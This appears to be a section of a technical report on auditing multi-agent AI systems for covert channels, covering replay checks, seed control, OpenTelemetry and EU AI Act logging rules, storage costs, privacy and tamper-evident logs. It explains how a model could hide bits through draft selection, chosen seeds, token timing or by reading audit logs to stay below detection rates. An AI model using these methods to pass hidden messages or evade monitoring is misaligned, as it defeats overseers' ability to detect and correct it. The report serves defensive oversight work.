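Replay tests the sampler, not the model, and this is its most important limit for agent systems. If a model has learned to write "finished" whenever a secret bit in its prompt is 1, it passes the replay, because the trusted copy has the same weights and reads the same prompt. Rinberg and colleagues say that their method does not defend against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

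A clean replay is still useful in such a case because it largely rules out a tampered sampler, so the auditor can focus on the model and its prompt. With a replayable log, the auditor can also change the secret in the prompt and run the recorded message through the model again. If "finished" has a probability of 99% with the real secret and 12.5% with the altered one, the word provides about 3 bits of evidence that A's wording depends on the secret. But an honest report also depends on what is in the prompt, so this test works best for details that should not influence the message, such as a password in the prompt for a weather summary. The auditor also has to guess which detail to change.

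### Who chooses the seed

Replay shows that a message follows from its seed, but this proves very little if the sender chose the seed. The sender could try many seeds, keep the draft that suits its purpose, and log that draft with its real seed, and every token would still match on replay.

A sender that chooses which of $n$ drafts to send can convey at most $\log_2 n$ bits through that choice, so four drafts allow 2 bits and 256 drafts allow 8. With four drafts per message, 1,000 messages could convey up to 2,000 bits this way, and every message would still pass replay.

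The seed therefore has to come from a system that the sender doesn't control. In an appendix, Rinberg and colleagues require trusted random numbers that are tied to the request and that no attacker can influence, although their main description of the attacker allows outside users to set the seed. An agent that starts other agents through an API may also be able to set their seeds, and could then use those seeds to pass information to anyone who reads the log.

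It also matters when the sender learns the seed. An operator can publish a digest of the seed before generation and reveal the seed afterwards, which proves that nobody changed it in between, but a server that needs the seed to sample will still know it. The sequential test always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in advance. To keep attackers from learning it early, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest an isolated sampler or a commit-then-reveal protocol. For example, a server might have to commit to its scores for a position before it receives that position's random numbers. They doubt that a seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server.

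Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set the seed for each request, so that customers can check open models themselves. But Rinberg and colleagues advise against letting users set seeds or see log-probabilities, because both can help the recipient of a hidden message. An operator can partly address both concerns by choosing the seeds itself and giving them only to the auditor, after the message has been sent.

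Even a trusted seed doesn't help if the sender can ask for another draft and nobody records the first. Systems often discard drafts for legitimate reasons, for instance when a tool call contains faulty JSON or when the software generates several answers and keeps the best. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a limit on retries that auditors can check. The log should keep every draft with its token IDs, its seed and the reason for discarding it. If the trusted system derives each seed from the request number and the attempt number, an auditor who finds only attempt 3 of a message knows that two drafts are missing and can ask why they were discarded.

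## What current standards and rules record, and what fuller logs cost

Neither the most widely used open standard for tracing AI software nor the European law on AI record-keeping requires token IDs or token times, so an operator who wants to keep them has to arrange it independently. The standard requires logging a seed only if the request contains one. Most of these fields take little storage, so the stronger objections to keeping them concern privacy and who controls the log.

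### OpenTelemetry, field by field

OpenTelemetry's conventions give every field a requirement level. Software that follows them must fill in required fields, must fill in conditionally required fields when the stated condition holds, and should fill in recommended fields. It leaves opt-in fields empty unless the operator turns them on. The levels below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers single calls to a model.

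| Data | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Text of prompts, instructions and replies | Opt-in |
| Input and output token counts | Recommended |
| Stop reason | Recommended |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, output limit | Recommended |
| Name of the model that answered | Recommended |
| Seed | Required if the request contains one |
| Conversation identifier | Required when available |
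| Parent link, start time, end time | Part of OpenTelemetry's general span format |
| Token IDs | No field |
| Log-probabilities | No field |
| Time of each token | No field |

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields for AI software, adds a count of reasoning tokens and the time until the first piece of a streamed reply arrives. The client measures that time, so it includes any gateway or network delay. The section of the span conventions on streamed pieces contains only the word "TODO".

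With the default settings, a log includes token counts but not message text, which the conventions treat as too large and sensitive to capture automatically. An auditor could use the counts to test message lengths, but couldn't check the counts against the text.

Even when text logging is switched on, the log may not hold an exact copy, because the conventions allow software to shorten messages. If a 1,000-token message loses its second half in the log, the remaining text encodes to about 500 tokens, and the ratio of generated to canonical tokens rises to 2, which looks the same as a model writing in unusually small tokens. Operators can also install a hook, a small program that can alter messages before they are logged. If a hook removes invisible characters, the logged text won't show that they were there.

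The seed field holds the seed from the request, but that seed may never have reached the sampler. The list also has no fields for the versions of the tokenizer, chat template and sampler, which are all needed for a replay.

Metrics combine many calls and take up little space, but they lose detail about individual messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* sorts token counts into ranges, and one recommended range runs from 256 to 1,024, so messages of 300 and 1,000 tokens look the same. If a provider reports both used and billable tokens, the software has to record the billable number. OpenTelemetry also collects the time per streamed piece as a histogram, which discards the order of the intervals, and that order carried the entire signal in the earlier message with 500 short and 500 long intervals.

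Parent links are more useful when they cross from one machine to another. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes how this works for the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call outside tools. The agent's software sends its trace identifiers with the call, so the tool's server can attach its own spans to the same trace. Both sides need software that supports this. A gateway can't record planning or local tool use that never passes through it.

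### Whether the conventions are stable

In the project's own table for model calls, every field specific to AI has the status "Development". Only general fields, such as the type of error and the server's address, are stable. Descriptions on other websites differ. Business Tech Navigator describes a release that standardizes how software records model calls, while OpenObserve, a vendor, says stability varies from one part of the conventions to another.

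In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions into their own repository. Its front page listed no releases, and the entry for the schema's address was another "TODO". When Wang checked on August 21, the conventions were still marked "Development", meaning they were not yet stable, and had no official release. OpenTelemetry's blog posts from October 29 to November 16 don't announce one either, and there is no sign that the conventions became stable in the autumn.

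Field names can differ within one system. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions renamed the field for the provider, and OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older logging software not to switch to newer conventions by default. A search for the new name can therefore miss calls logged under the old one, so each log entry should record which version of the conventions it uses.

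### What engines and providers return

A standard field for token IDs would help only operators who can get the IDs. The table compares vLLM, running on the operator's own server, with two commercial interfaces.

| Data | vLLM | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Prompt and reply, on request | None | Optional field for the reply |
| Log-probabilities | Chosen token and, by default, up to 20 alternatives | Up to 20 alternatives; for GPT-6 models, only with reasoning effort "none" | Chosen token, alternatives and average |
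| Seed | The operator can save the sampler's own | At most the seed that the customer sent | At most the seed that the customer sent |
| Token times | The engine's clock | Arrival times | Arrival times |

vLLM can return token IDs through its `return_token_ids` option. Google's optional field for them may be empty in practice, and Claude's interface returned none in tests by Chatzi and colleagues.

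OpenAI's customers can sometimes recover the missing token IDs. Each log-probability entry contains the token's bytes, and a byte-pair vocabulary normally has one ID for each string of bytes. If OpenAI has published the model's vocabulary, the customer can look up the IDs of the reply. This doesn't work for hidden reasoning, or for models that return no log-probabilities.

For everything else, the customer depends on the provider to keep the records and hand them over after an incident. A contract could require both. Without one, the provider may be the only party with the evidence, even when its own model is under suspicion.

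### The Orange Book

The older *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, graded the security of computer systems partly on how they dealt with covert channels. From class B2 upwards, a system had to be able to audit events that a program might use to exploit a covert storage channel. From class B3, developers also had to search for timing channels.

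The Orange Book also considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but recommended being able to audit any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. The 1,000-token message from the earlier examples takes about 50 seconds to write. The order of its token intervals could carry about 20 bits per second and its word choices up to 3.7, both far above the audit threshold. The 20 bits that a sender could hide from a replay amount to 0.4 bits per second, which is also above the threshold. A channel that sends one bit per minute, as a long or short pause, falls below it.

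That threshold may be too lenient for agents. At 1 bit every 10 seconds, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about 21 minutes, and many agents run for hours.

Gligor's 1993 guide required the records of such an audit to show that a program had used a channel and to identify both sender and receiver. A sender should not be able to avoid the audit, and honest activity should not trigger it. These aims still fit a system of agents, although the guide was written for operating systems. The Orange Book is now a precedent rather than a current rule, because the US government later replaced it with an international standard, the Common Criteria.

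### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The events must be relevant to finding risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses it.

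The article lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, most likely data protection law, provides otherwise.

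These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of the three articles mentions token IDs, token times, log-probabilities or seeds. Article 12 does cover events relevant to finding risks, so a provider whose risk assessment lists covert messages between agents would find it harder to defend a log that can't be used to detect them. But the article is broadly worded, and a regulator might not accept this argument. Many agent systems, including most that write code or search for information, probably aren't high-risk.

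The retention rule could discourage detailed logging. If token data counts as part of the automatically generated log, a provider that records it may have to keep it for six months.

### Storage for a million messages a day

A 1,000-token English message takes about 4 kilobytes (KB) as text. The table is based on an assumed 4 bytes for each token ID or log-probability and 8 bytes for each time. Each of the 20 alternatives needs an ID and a log-probability.

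| Field | One message | A million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| Token IDs | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| Time of each token | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| Log-probability of each chosen token | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| Top 20 alternatives | 160 KB | 160 GB |
| Seed | 8 bytes | 8 MB |

A million messages a day produce 20 GB without the alternatives, five times as much as the text alone, and 180 GB with them. Over six months, the totals are about 3.7 terabytes (TB) and 33 TB. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much data costs about $73 a month without the alternatives and $660 with them. Generating a billion tokens a day would cost $1,000 a day at an assumed $1 per million tokens, so storage is a small part of the total cost.

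The seed takes almost no storage, and it lets an auditor catch a sender that matches the model's probabilities exactly. The list of alternative tokens makes up almost nine tenths of the full log, but an operator can keep most of its value by storing only the entropy and variance at each position, which take 8 KB per message instead of 160 KB. Those two numbers are enough for the surprisal test on a whole message, though rank checks still need the list or a replay.

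If a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token of its answer, the log without alternatives grows from 20 to 220 GB a day.

Prompts can take even more space if the software saves each one in full. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, and each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, which grows by 1,000 tokens per call. Saving all 50 prompts this way takes 5.1 MB (1,275,000 token IDs), while saving only the new tokens, with a link to the earlier ones, takes 200 KB. When the template removes old reasoning or the software summarises the history, the log has to store the changed part again.

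The burden of fuller logs also depends on how the software arranges the data. Greptime explains that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as its own event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search. Recording an event for every token would produce roughly a thousand times as many. Storing one list of token IDs and one list of times per message, separately from the span but with a reference from it, avoids this. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for large or sensitive content in production, but has not yet documented a common format for the references.

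### Sensitive fields and who may read them

A detailed log collects private data that an ordinary one would omit. Token IDs are as sensitive as the text, because anyone with the tokenizer can decode them. If an operator deletes a customer's messages but keeps the token IDs, the messages can still be recovered.

A log that stores the 20 most likely tokens at each position may reveal things the model never wrote. Suppose a patient's diagnosis is in model A's prompt, and A leaves it out of a message to model B. The name of the illness may still be among the 20 tokens logged at some position.

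Some privacy settings protect less than they seem to. Wang describes a setting in one vendor's gateway that removes inputs and outputs from exported records but keeps token counts and response times. Eavesdroppers have used such data to work out the topic of a conversation. They would learn more from precise token times, so those times need the same protection as text.

An operator who stores messages and token data separately can restrict them to auditors while still giving engineers access to counts and errors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* provides an opt-in record that can hold inputs and outputs apart from the traces.

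The agents under audit should not have access to the log. An agent that can read it could learn how often unusual token splits or long pauses occur in honest messages and stay within that rate. It could also use the log to pass messages, since any other agent with access could read every field it can influence. The Orange Book already required systems to limit who could read audit data and to protect it from changes.

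The operator may also be an audited party. A company that investigates its own agents after an incident has reasons to find little wrong, and it controls the records. An outside auditor therefore needs a copy of them, or at least a way to check that the company hasn't changed the originals.

### Smaller and safer logs

*Sampling* keeps the full record for a random share of the traffic. Suppose an operator handles a million messages a day and keeps 1% of them, and a sender hides data in 100 of the million. The sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of those 100 messages. If the sender hides data in only one message, the chance is 1%.

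Tests that pool messages also take longer. To collect ten messages from one agent, the auditor has to wait until the agent has sent about 1,000. If each message sent hides 20 bits, the agent has leaked about 20,000 bits by then.

Sampling single messages does the most damage to the record of message order. The log contains both messages in a linked pair only once in 10,000 times. Sampling whole tasks and keeping every message in them is better. The software should choose the tasks before the agents start, in a way the agents can't predict. The seed and the links between messages take so little space that the operator can keep them for every task.

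*Short retention* limits how much a thief could steal, but it makes slow senders harder to detect. An earlier test of message order needed about 70 repetitions of a task. If the agents do that task once a day and the operator deletes everything after 30 days, the auditor never has enough data. The operator can keep the test going for months by updating a running score before deleting the messages, but then nobody can check whether an old alarm was false or apply tests invented later to the deleted messages.

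Different log fields can be kept for different lengths of time. Log-probabilities should be deleted first, because they are the only token data that an auditor may be able to recompute. Keeping the alternatives for 30 days and everything else for six months takes about 8.5 TB instead of 33 TB.

With *hashing and later disclosure*, the operator keeps the records and gives the auditor only their digests. The operator adds a long random number to each record before computing its digest, because otherwise anyone with the digest could find out whether a message was "yes" or "no" by hashing both. If an investigation starts, the operator hands over the record and its random number, and the auditor checks that they produce the same digest. Separate digests for text, times and token IDs let the operator disclose the times without revealing the text.

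Until the operator discloses the records, the auditor can't run any test, because a digest contains no usable information about lengths, splits or pauses. This approach therefore helps an investigation but can't trigger one. To find unsuspected leaks, the auditor could collect a day's digests and only then pick a random 1% of the records for disclosure, so the operator would have no chance to clean up those records first. If the operator claims to have lost a record, the digest proves that it existed but not what was in it.

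*Append-only storage* makes later changes visible. In a common design, each new digest also covers the one before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is record $i$, $H$ is the function that computes digests, and $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Changing record 5 changes $h_5$ and every digest after it. If the operator sends the latest digest to the auditor every hour, it can rewrite only the records of the current hour without being caught. The chain doesn't help if a record never entered the log. One of OpenTelemetry's posts from November 2026 points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Regular entries that confirm the logger is running, together with sequence numbers from the sender, help to distinguish the two.

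Append-only storage keeps all recorded evidence, but it conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The operator can encrypt each record with its own key and build the chain from the encrypted records. Destroying a key then makes that record unreadable, but auditors can still verify the rest of the chain. They can also confirm that the operator didn't replace the unreadable record, but can no longer test it for a covert channel.
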